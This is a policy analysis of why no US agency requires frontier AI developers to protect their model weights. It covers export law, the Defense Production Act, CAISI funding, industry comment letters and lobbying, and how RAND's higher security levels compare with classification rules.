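No federal agency has clear power to tell a private company how well to protect model weights it keeps in the United States. BIS has the strongest legal tools, but it depends on another Commerce Department office, CAISI, to assess models, and CAISI can only advise. In June 2026, President Trump assigned responsibility for the most advanced models mainly to the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), none of which regulates AI developers.

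This division of power explains fairly well why no agency set security levels on its own, but not why Congress never gave one of them the power to do so.

| Agency | Power over security at a developer's own facilities | Relevant expertise | Current instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Indirect, through export licenses; can also demand information | Export enforcement | None on domestic weight security |
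| NIST and CAISI | None | Technical standards and model testing | Write voluntary guidance; cooperate with developers |
| CISA | None; its binding directives cover civilian federal agencies | Network defense | Help design the voluntary framework for early access to models |
| NSA | None outside national security systems | Methods of foreign intelligence services | Decide which models count as covered; help industry with security |
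| Energy Department | None over commercial AI | Nuclear security, supercomputing | Help industry with security |
| General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP | Only over cloud services sold to the government | Vetting of cloud services | None on developers' weights |
| Pentagon | Only over its contractors | Military and classified systems | Write the framework in Section 1513 |

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., July 2024) sorts existing laws by how useful they would be for overseeing AI. It lists the Defense Production Act, export regulations, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding and the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection powers as particularly promising. But the paper covers AI oversight in general, and a duty to reach SL3 is harder to fit under these laws than a duty to report test results. The Federal Trade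 Commission, for instance, could probably act against a developer that falsely advertised its security, but a developer that made no security promises would face little risk of enforcement.

### How far export law reaches

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or releases it to a foreign person in the United States. A developer that keeps its weights in Texas and lets only Americans work with them doesn't need a license. If Chinese spies stole the weights and took them abroad, it would be difficult to argue that the developer had exported them.

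In June 2026 the Commerce Department stretched the law to restrict every foreign person's access to an Anthropic model. According to Mayer Brown, its letter to Anthropic relied on two provisions. One authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS inform a company that it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. These provisions had never been used this way before. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user doesn't receive the code or other technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

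The legal case for controlling weights is stronger than for controlling remote access, because someone who receives the weights has the technology itself. BIS could also use export law to influence security at US companies. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and BIS could require a license before those researchers worked with the weights, then grant it only to companies that met SL3.

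Commerce came close to a bargain of this kind two weeks after its first letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again without a license. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, and noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards". He didn't elaborate, so the commitment may not concern weights. Still, the exchange suggests that Commerce can get security commitments from a developer without a new law.

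This would be a crude way to impose security levels on the whole industry. It would not cover the developer in Texas with only American staff, and it would give other developers a reason to keep foreign researchers away from the weights instead of improving security. It would also probably happen in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that Commerce may have no alternative to one-off, private directives unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules.

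### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President several powers over private industry for national defense, including the power to demand information under Title VII. Biden relied on that power when he ordered developers to report on their weights, according to Lawfare. BIS also surveys whole industries. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing in the defense industry, according to Newsroom America.

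BIS can presumably question the largest AI developers in the same way, so a lack of legal authority doesn't explain why the government stopped asking about weight security in 2025. However, the maximum fine for refusing to answer is only $10,000 under current law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

Requiring a company to protect its weights would take a stronger power than information gathering. The obvious candidate is Title I, which lets the President make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. In February 2026, Pentagon officials warned Anthropic that they might invoke the act to get broader use of its technology, according to the Associated Press. Some experts told the AP that this would be unprecedented and could lead to legal challenges. Lawfare called a move from information gathering to Title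 I an "enormous escalation". It added that Biden's use of the act makes it harder to argue that the law doesn't cover AI at all, but doesn't make every demand lawful.

An official who wanted to use Title I for weight security could argue that Congress defined national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, and that frontier models are now critical infrastructure. The official could also require a developer to accept a federal contract with strict security terms.

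The counterargument is that Title I exists to get the government goods and services it needs, and an order for a developer to guard its own property better doesn't supply any. The Congressional Research Service adds that the President must find the material to be scarce and essential to national defense. Model weights may not count as scarce, since a developer can copy them freely. A contract with security terms has a stronger legal basis, but it's unclear how far the terms could apply beyond the copy that serves the government. A court would probably be skeptical of a general security mandate under Title I.

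Even Biden's milder use of the act drew opposition. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, pointed out that his order relied on a national defense law but was motivated partly by concerns about algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. That criticism applies much less to weight security, since theft by a foreign intelligence service is an ordinary defense concern.

Most of the act will also expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. Congress set that date in early September in a stopgap funding law (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), a few sections are permanent, including the one on voluntary agreements with industry but not the one on gathering information. If the act lapsed again, as it did for several weeks in autumn 2025,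 the government could still make voluntary agreements with developers but would lose this power to demand answers from them.

### The limits of procurement

The government can set security terms for its suppliers without these legal difficulties. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report based on interviews and seven existing security regimes, sketched an extension of FedRAMP that would authorize AI developers for federal use at three levels. The White House budget office could start it through policy guidance and procurement rules.

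The authors saw two limits to this approach. It would cover only developers that choose to sell to the government, and very strict requirements might deter some of them. The levels would also depend on the sensitivity of the government's data rather than the strength of the attacker.

Mitch and colleagues rated government-enforced standards as the best protection against foreign states and the heaviest burden on industry. That option would require new legislation and a new Commerce Department institute with powers to inspect developers, test their defenses and penalize them.

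### Agencies that can help but not compel

NIST and its AI office, CAISI, write voluntary standards and test models under voluntary agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but that nobody in the government or at the frontier companies is legally required to listen to them.

The NSA probably knows more than any other agency about what an OC5 attacker can do. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA, an intelligence agency, make the final decision on which models count as covered frontier models, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The order makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA responsible for the voluntary framework around those models. Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST. The order doesn't mention BIS, which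 has the most legal power over model weights, so BIS has no formal part in deciding which models need special treatment.

Three days after signing that order, Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to work with industry to improve the security of data centers and advanced AI. This work could include sharing information, running joint tests and providing technical support. The memorandum is the closest thing any agency has to a current instruction on the security of private developers, but it doesn't require companies to accept the help.

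The Energy Department has long protected nuclear secrets. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI from Commerce to Energy or another department, because Commerce's mission to promote growth could conflict with safety. Energy's nuclear powers currently offer little basis for regulating AI, and Bullock et al. place the Atomic Energy Act among the less promising statutes for doing so.

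### What Loper Bright changed

An agency that stretched an old statute to cover weight security would have a harder time in court now than a few years ago. From 1984, judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, about four weeks after RAND published its scale. Judges now decide for themselves what a law means, though they may still find the agency's reading persuasive.

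If BIS required SL3 on the theory that leaving weights within reach of foreign hackers amounts to exporting them, government lawyers would have to convince a judge that this is the best reading of the statute, which looks very difficult. Before *Loper Bright*, they would only have had to show that the reading was reasonable. An agency that claimed its power to demand information includes a power to demand security would have the same problem.

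*Loper Bright* matters less for export controls than for most regulation, because the Court based the decision on the Administrative Procedure Act and Congress exempted export control decisions from most of that act. Companies can still argue that Commerce went beyond its statute, as Anthropic's customer did, but judges are often reluctant to second-guess the government on national security. The Biden administration also kept regulating after the decision where it had a clear statute, and BIS both proposed its reporting rule and issued the diffusion rule.

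*Loper Bright* gives agencies a good reason to wait for legislation, but it gives Congress no reason to delay, because the Court left Congress free to delegate such choices explicitly. A law could tell the Commerce Department to set security levels for frontier developers according to the attackers they are likely to face, and judges would then mainly check that the department stayed within the law's limits.

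### Money and staff

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a fund for modernizing government technology. The think tank estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, including overhead, so the budget would cover about 43 people and leave nothing for computing power. CAISI's British counterpart has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The table compares the current budget with various proposals.

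| CAISI's annual funding | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2026 | About $15 million |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, a pending House bill | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress' estimate for a limited center | $26 million |
| President's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million |
| Institute for Progress' estimate for a fully equipped center | $84 million |
| Draft of the Great American AI Act | $100 million |

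The Institute for Progress thinks a limited center could run basic tests and write baseline standards, but could not proactively protect AI companies' intellectual property from security threats. So even if Congress fully funded the President's request, CAISI would probably still lack money for the work closest to weight security. The think tank wants Congress to spend more, and its figures are rough estimates, but officials don't seem to dispute that more money would help. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told the House in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

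Political decisions that were not about saving money have also weakened CAISI. In June 2025 Commerce turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, with more emphasis on national security and foreign AI. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about those reports (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

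BIS asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, according to S&P Global (2026). The increase alone is more than twice what the Institute for Progress thinks a fully equipped CAISI would need. But BIS would still rely on others for technical judgment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House in July that assessing models was CAISI's job. He also said the action against Anthropic rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, while Transformer concluded that CAISI's tests had little influence on the outcome. Both may be right, because officials can read a technical assessment and still decide on other grounds.

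CISA had about 3,300 employees at the start of 2025 and lost roughly a third of them that year. Several weeks after Anthropic released Mythos to selected organizations in 2026, CISA still had no access to it, according to the Institute for Progress. CISA's cooperation with industry also depends on temporary legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. These protections expire on December 11, and banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend them until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

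Executive Order 14409 added work but relies on existing appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service, which also noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested 2027 funds for the vulnerability clearinghouse it has to run. Trump also wanted more cybersecurity specialists hired through the U.S. Tech Force, a federal hiring program launched in December 2025. By the time he signed the order in June, the program had brought in only 10 employees of any kind, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

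### Why Congress did not supply the authority

To say that no agency has the authority is mostly to say that Congress hasn't passed a law granting it. Congress therefore has to act, but there must be some other reason why it hasn't.

Congress had a suitable occasion to add a duty to protect model weights in April 2026, when a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill to renew the Defense Production Act. The bill includes no such duty, though it would set up a subcommittee to study AI and other emerging technologies. It would also narrow Title I, so that the President could use it only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI a firm legal basis but no power to bind developers. The Great American AI Act, as drafted, would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor without requiring them to follow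 the auditor's recommendations.

Missing authority doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The best test so far is the Pentagon, which Congress told in December 2025 to write security requirements for its AI contractors. Almost a year later, it has published none. The administration also evidently doesn't always wait for clear authority when it considers something urgent. Commerce acted against Anthropic on a novel and contested reading of its powers, within days of a presidential order that promised voluntary cooperation.

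Kessler's testimony also suggests reluctance to regulate more than inability. When a Republican congressman asked whether Congress should scrutinize BIS's policies instead of funding more enforcement, Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Agencies seem to lack capacity mainly because Congress has not made security levels a priority. They would have few companies to supervise, at most 15 by BIS's 2024 estimate. A team of 100 specialists would cost about $35 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate, roughly a fifth of the increase BIS requested for enforcement. Congress could easily afford that if it wanted security levels.

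But weak capacity can also cause delay. An agency with 40 technical staff and many other duties is unlikely to draft a standard nobody has asked for, and legislators may hesitate to give it powers it clearly can't use. More funding wouldn't solve this immediately, because people who understand weight security can usually earn far more at the companies they would inspect. The quickest remedy would be to borrow specialists from the NSA and the Energy Department, but the Institute for Progress regards such transfers as a stopgap that wouldn't be enough even for a limited CAISI.

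## Comment letters and lobbying: what companies asked for

No agency has publicly proposed graded security levels for model weights that would apply to developers in general, which is the main reason there is no documented case of AI companies defeating them. Companies and trade associations opposed frequent reporting, limits on chip exports and anything that looked like a license to release models. Some developers asked the government for more help with security, but even Anthropic, which made detailed requests about protecting weights, did not ask for a compulsory level.

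### Comments on the 2024 reporting rule

The proposed BIS rule would have required developers to tell the government how they protected their weights, so it gave companies an early chance to object to federal involvement in weight security. The main trade associations did not raise that objection. They complained mainly that quarterly reports were too much work and that the answers might leak. These complaints appear in comments from SIIA (2024), which has nearly 400 members in software and information services, CCIA (2024), which represents internet and telecommunications companies, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024).

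Of these commenters, only METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, mentioned RAND's scale. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR suggested that BIS consider asking each developer which measures from each of RAND's five levels it had adopted and which it had not.

| Commenter | Reporting schedule | Handling of the answers | Questions about weight security |
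|---|---|---|---|
| SIIA | Once or twice a year | Isolated storage, strict access controls, no email | No objection |
| CCIA | Once or twice a year, with 60 days for follow-up questions | Secure submission, exemption from public records requests | No objection |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Once a year | Secure storage, exemption from public records requests | No objection |
| METR | No comment | Encrypted email, strict access controls | Wanted answers based on RAND's levels |

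BIS had estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. All three associations thought this was too low. Even if the true figure were ten times BIS's estimate, each company would need fewer than two full-time employees to do the work, which is a small cost for a frontier developer.

Leaks are a more serious worry, because a description of a developer's defenses would help attackers get past them. SIIA wanted BIS to store the answers in an isolated environment, control who could see them and restrict how they could be taken out. RAND recommends similar protections for model weights.

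The associations' silence about the weight questions is only weak evidence that they supported those questions. BIS was particularly interested in comments on the schedule, data storage and reporting thresholds, according to *Proposed AI Reporting Requirements* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024), and the associations mostly answered what BIS had asked. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, did the same. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) noted that the rule covered cybersecurity but criticized the use of computing thresholds.

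One of SIIA's requests would have worked against METR's idea. SIIA wanted companies to be able to give more open-ended answers because safety practices were still changing. That is reasonable for a new field, but officials would have found 15 open-ended answers harder to compare than 15 checklists.

### Comments on the diffusion rule

The export rule of January 2025 drew much more hostility, nearly all of it about chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the 11-page comment that the Semiconductor Industry Association sent to BIS. The association objected to the rule's three groups of countries, the exclusion of more than 20 NATO allies from the top group, and the caps on computing power, which it thought would push customers toward foreign suppliers. It also doubted that BIS had enough staff to enforce the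 rule. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also criticized the rule.

OpenAI's criticism was more limited than that list suggests. Two months after the rule came out, OpenAI (2025) proposed to the White House that it keep the three groups of countries but move many more countries into the top one and drop the caps there. It also suggested security requirements for data centers in the top group, including constantly updated controls on cybersecurity, staff and "model weight security". Data centers in riskier countries would have to meet those requirements and add further safeguards against chip diversion.

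A leading developer had thus proposed graded security requirements that covered weights. These would have applied only abroad and depended on the host country's record, not on the attacker. OpenAI was less keen on export controls for the weights themselves. It wrote that such controls, "if any", should balance protecting American technology against the need to spread American models.

Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and strengthen it. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged BIS not to pause the rule while revising it, because Chinese companies would use the time to stockpile chips. It also asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", but most of the letter was about chips and smuggling. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the rule, since a chip shortage holds back its Chinese competitors.

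### What developers wanted in the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. This was a better opportunity to discuss weight security because companies could raise any subject.

Meta was the most worried about government control of weights because it wanted to protect open models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that most of Meta's submission defended models that anyone can download, and that it opposed export controls on them. Meta had no reason to ask for help guarding weights it gives away. It could still have accepted an SL3 requirement for closed models, since that would not have applied to its Llama models.

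OpenAI opposed domestic mandates more broadly. It wanted companies to work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis" and, in return, to receive protection from state rules on frontier model security. It cited as an example SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable cybersecurity precautions, among many other duties. OpenAI's request is the clearest sign that a developer wanted to avoid a legal duty to take such precautions, although the bill had no graded levels and OpenAI did not single out its security provisions.

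OpenAI also complained about FedRAMP, the graded federal scheme for cloud services. It said approval took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for commercial equivalents, with no clear evidence that government data was any safer. It proposed a faster route based on criteria such as a standard commercial security audit and a recent outside attack test. This complaint was about selling to the government, but a developer would probably object in the same way to a weight-security certificate that took a year to get, because frontier models can go out of date sooner than that.

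OpenAI also wanted classified intelligence about threats from foreign states and faster security clearances for its facilities. It was willing to work closely with the security agencies if it could set the terms.

Anthropic asked for considerably more. In a section on improving the security of frontier developers "dramatically", Anthropic (2025) argued that the theft of a single frontier model could undermine the whole system of chip controls, because the thief would get the product of all that computing power without needing the chips. It made several requests that bear directly on weights:

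- NIST standards for the digital and physical security of the computing clusters that train and run AI
- NIST standards for hardware that keeps weights encrypted even while a model is running
- security requirements in federal purchasing, as an incentive for developers
- a study by the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence of the advanced security that highly autonomous models might need
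- regular exchange of threat intelligence, and faster clearances for industry staff

Of these requests, the study came closest to RAND's higher levels, because its premise was that more capable models might need stronger protection. Congress later took up the idea of using federal purchasing in Section 1513, but there is no evidence that it did so because of Anthropic.

Anthropic said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the Plan's recommendations reflected its submission. But Anthropic had asked for security standards for AI clusters in general, while the Plan called for high-security standards only for data centers that the military and intelligence agencies use. The developer wanted broader standards than the White House proposed, which counts against industry resistance as an explanation.

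Anthropic's proposals on weight security all called for standards, incentives and help rather than mandates. An earlier Anthropic statement, *Security controls including securing model weights*, similarly favored regulatory approaches that "encourage" strong security. The company has asked for mandates in other areas. It told the White House that developers should have to test their models if evidence emerged of critical national security risks, and by August 2026 it was pushing for compulsory testing of sufficiently capable models, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*. It seems to have decided that a testing mandate was more urgent than a security mandate, or easier to win.

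The other large companies' positions are less clear. In its own summary, Google put the most emphasis on investment in AI, including energy supply, and it wanted export controls that protect national security without hindering American exports. Microsoft criticized the diffusion rule, but not in a way that shows what it thought of the storage conditions. Nvidia sells chips, so it had far more at stake in the caps than in the rules on weights.

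Google and Microsoft also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) asked for federal research on AI security, American leadership on international standards, and voluntary testing by government experts. It did not ask for security levels, even though the Forum has a program on securing frontier models. The omission is weak evidence of any one member's position, because a joint letter can include only requests that all members accept.

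### The executive order withdrawn in May 2026

The best-documented case of technology executives stopping a federal AI measure involved an executive order on voluntary testing. President Trump called off the signing on May 21, 2026, a few hours before the ceremony, when executives he had invited were already traveling to Washington.

According to the Washington Times (2026), the draft would have let developers give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before anyone else received them. It also included a classified test of hacking abilities and a policy against foreign theft of intellectual property, both of which Trump kept in the order he signed in June. The Times's clause-by-clause account listed no duty for developers to secure their weights.

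SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the White House had shared the text of the executive order with private-sector representatives late on Tuesday, May 19. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied influencing the decision and wrote on X that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign.

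Sacks's reasons are the best known. A venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, he had reportedly said earlier that week that he would not oppose the testing program. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) relays a Politico story that Sacks then told Trump the program could become a licensing system in practice and slow releases. He also feared that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Both objections would apply at least as strongly to voluntary security levels, which a later government could make mandatory with small wording changes.

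Industry was divided, however. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the program, and Axios found that technology companies broadly supported testing. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* attributes the opponents' success to their appeal to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted faster AI development.

The phone calls probably mattered, but those officials may not have needed much persuading. Trump already disliked the idea. One of Axios' sources said he "just hates regulation", and he told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. Agencies had also spent weeks fighting over who should run the tests, and they had not settled the matter. Commerce wanted to keep the job, the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over, and one person in the industry questioned what expertise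 the Treasury had.

On June 2, Trump signed a revised order that cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* calls this the most significant change and a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter period. A source also told Axios that Sacks had kept the framework voluntary when others were pushing to make it mandatory, and had limited the order to advanced models.

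The last two of these were smaller changes than they sound, because the May draft already was voluntary, disclaimed any power to require licenses, and had a threshold for "covered" models. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) reported that Sacks praised the order after the signing for forbidding a licensing regime. His main achievement was probably keeping the order from becoming stricter.

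None of this removed a security requirement for weights, because none existed. The signed order promises security for models that developers share with the government, but an article on the legal site Mondaq notes that officials still had to work out the details, including safeguards for model weights. The shorter access period slightly reduces the risk of theft from a government server, although nobody involved seems to have argued for it for that reason.

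Other groups lobbied for stricter rules. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter that week urging the President to test and approve powerful models before release. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that 87 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. These campaigners, too, wanted control over what companies release, and there was no comparable campaign for protection against theft.

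### Private drafts and lobbying records

Public comment files don't include the conversations that decided the fate of the May order, or most of what happened afterwards. While the administration was writing the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June, the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to SmarterX's summary of a report in The Information. On August 3, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported a wider invitation to companies.

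The White House still had not published the finished framework in September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) was still asking who had access to it. Stan (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026) wrote that the preview had largely left out open-source developers and that a coalition from both left and right wanted the text published.

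This gap in the evidence is serious because the public would not know if an early draft had included a request for developers to meet SL3 and the three companies had removed it, or if the companies had asked for stronger security terms and officials had refused. In a normal rulemaking, an outsider can compare the proposal with the final rule and read the comment letters submitted in between.

Lobbying disclosures don't show what companies asked for on weight security. A company reports a single total for each quarter and lists the subjects its lobbyists worked on, but doesn't say how much it spent on each. OpenAI could report millions of dollars for "artificial intelligence" without revealing whether any of it concerned weights, so quoting such totals here would be misleading. Disclosures can also omit lobbying by executives, because a chief executive who occasionally calls the President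 usually doesn't have to register as a lobbyist.

Companies and experts sometimes object publicly when the government acts suddenly. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the department to lift the restrictions, according to a news-agency story in the Miami Herald. A sudden order to meet SL3 would probably have produced similar letters, for or against it.

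### How much industry resistance explains

Two federal rules with substantial provisions on weight security came to nothing, and in both cases companies had been fighting other provisions. Trade associations wanted the reporting rule to require less frequent reports and give them more confidentiality, but the rule ended because Trump revoked the order behind it. The diffusion rule is stronger evidence of industry influence, because Commerce's stated reasons for abandoning it closely matched the chip makers' complaints. Its conditions for storing weights were lost along with the chip caps, although OpenAI had proposed keeping something similar.

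Weak support probably mattered as much as resistance. Anthropic strongly defended the diffusion rule, but for its chip controls. No developer seems to have urged Commerce to keep the storage conditions even if it dropped the caps. A company has little reason to lobby for a rule that would raise its own costs, even if it thinks the rule would be good for the country.

Resistance could also work in advance, if officials don't propose levels because they expect to lose. This is plausible given the events of May 2026, when a voluntary order that two of the leading developers supported fell apart within two days of reaching the companies. An official planning a compulsory SL3 would have concluded that it would fail too. But the expectation of losing can't explain why nobody proposed levels in 2024, when the associations were asking for little more than fewer reports and better data security.

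No agency has proposed a security level for model weights, so it is impossible to test whether the companies furthest below one would resist it most. The early drafts of the August framework, with the edits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would be the most useful documents for determining how the companies respond when officials propose security terms.

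## Existing secrecy rules: whether high levels would work like classification

The security levels start to resemble the government's rules for state secrets at SL4, mainly in how a developer would have to treat its staff. SL5 requires the protection given to Top Secret material. SL2 and SL3 have no such requirements, so a fear of classification could explain why officials avoided the highest levels, but not why they required nothing at all. No official appears to have publicly given this fear as a reason.

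### How companies handle state secrets

Companies that hold classified information follow the National Industrial Security Program, one of the regimes that Mitch and colleagues studied for lessons on AI security. A company can get the required facility clearance only if a federal agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it for work that involves classified information. Its senior managers need clearances too, and it has to disclose any foreign ownership and limit those owners' influence.

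Each employee who handles the secrets needs a personnel clearance, which requires a background investigation and, with narrow exceptions, US citizenship. Cleared employees may see only what their jobs require. They handle the most sensitive intelligence in accredited rooms, which the company builds to government specifications to prevent eavesdropping. Nobody may bring a phone into these rooms. Before publishing anything related to the secrets, employees must submit it for government review.

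Thousands of companies work this way, including large engineering firms, so difficult technical work is possible under the system. But defense contractors can usually charge their security costs to the government. A frontier developer protecting its own product would have to absorb those costs or raise its prices.

The program also doesn't cover a developer's own weights. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. A model that a company trained with its own money for commercial sale meets none of these conditions.

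Nuclear knowledge is different because the Atomic Energy Act makes data about nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material "restricted data", whoever produced them. A private physicist's new bomb design is therefore secret from the moment it is written, even if no official has seen it. In 1979 the government used this doctrine to get a court order stopping *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb based largely on public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

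Congress would have to pass a new law to treat AI research this way. Security levels for weights would not depend on such a law, because a developer can secure its own property without the government classifying it.

### Foreign employees and export law

Export law can restrict what a company's foreign staff can see without making anything secret. According to *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (Brown, 2026), under the 2018 export control act a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign person in its US office has exported it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An engineer on a work visa counts as a foreign person, but a permanent resident does not. The company may need a license before the engineer can see the technology, depending on the technology and the engineer's nationality.

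The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 showed how disruptive such a restriction can be. According to Brown, Anthropic could not immediately keep foreign nationals out, so it blocked everyone's access to the Mythos and Fable models.

None of this depended on a developer's security level, so a developer at SL1 could face the same restriction, and one at SL4 could avoid it if Commerce never listed its model.

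### Where the likeness begins

The table compares the three upper levels with the rules for classified contract work.

| Subject | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 | Classified contract work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Background checks; repeated screening for people with access to weights | Insider-threat rules modeled on those for classified data and nuclear weapons | Nobody works alone with the system | Government clearance |
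| Foreign staff | No restriction | No restriction | Unclear | Almost entirely excluded |
| Buildings | At least two locked doors or checkpoints before the servers | No phones or laptops near the weights | Armed guards; Top Secret-equivalent protection | Accredited rooms for the most sensitive material |
| Networks | Restricted interfaces to the weights | Hardware limits on everything that leaves | Complete isolation, or tamperproof hardware | Government-approved systems |
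| Publication | No restriction | Details of the security system stay confidential | Same as SL4 | Government review |
| Investors | No restriction | Thorough vetting | Same as SL4 | Limits on foreign ownership and influence |

SL3 is close to how a careful defense supplier protects sensitive but unclassified information, and it uses the same NIST standard. One of its options for working with weights, an isolated room without electronic devices, looks like a room for classified work, but a developer could choose a different option.

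At SL4, RAND recommends two programs against insider threats. One covers everyone who can use the company's internal network or code, and should be at least as strict as the policy the government requires for handling classified data. The other covers people with direct access to the weights and follows the Pentagon's program for checking the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons. This second program would include some employee monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies.

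The broader program probably affects company culture more. Almost every engineer at a developer uses the internal network, so even a researcher who never touches the weights could notice the change. SL4 also includes occasional integrity tests of employees and gives the security team a veto over product and workplace decisions that may weaken security.

RAND considers government accreditation unnecessary even at SL5, so a private company could in principle apply the protections used for Top Secret material without becoming part of the government's classification system.

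It is unclear whether "equivalent" protection would include a citizenship requirement. RAND applies the term to systems and refers to the construction rules for secure rooms, which suggests a Canadian researcher could still work in one. A cautious agency might read it differently and require clearances. Whether citizenship is required is probably the most important detail to settle before anyone writes SL5 into a rule.

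### Locked weights and open research

The levels for weights barely limit what researchers may publish. Those limits are in the separate scale for research know-how. At level 4 of that scale, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend reviewing publications, setting strict rules on international travel, and requiring employees to report certain relationships. At level 5, employees could not work remotely on protected ideas, only people with clearances or an equivalent check could see some of those ideas, and the developer might need living quarters on site.

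A developer can choose different levels on the two scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that keeps its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. This is a good reply to the claim that protecting weights means closing down research. Weights are a few very large files, so a company can keep them behind a guarded door and still send the researchers who know its ideas to conferences.

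The separation between protecting weights and restricting publication may be harder to maintain politically. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A foreign company that learned the latest methods could save a great deal of computing power without stealing any weights. Officials who required SL4 to protect the American lead would soon have a reason to ask for limits on publication too, and it is reasonable to worry that they would.

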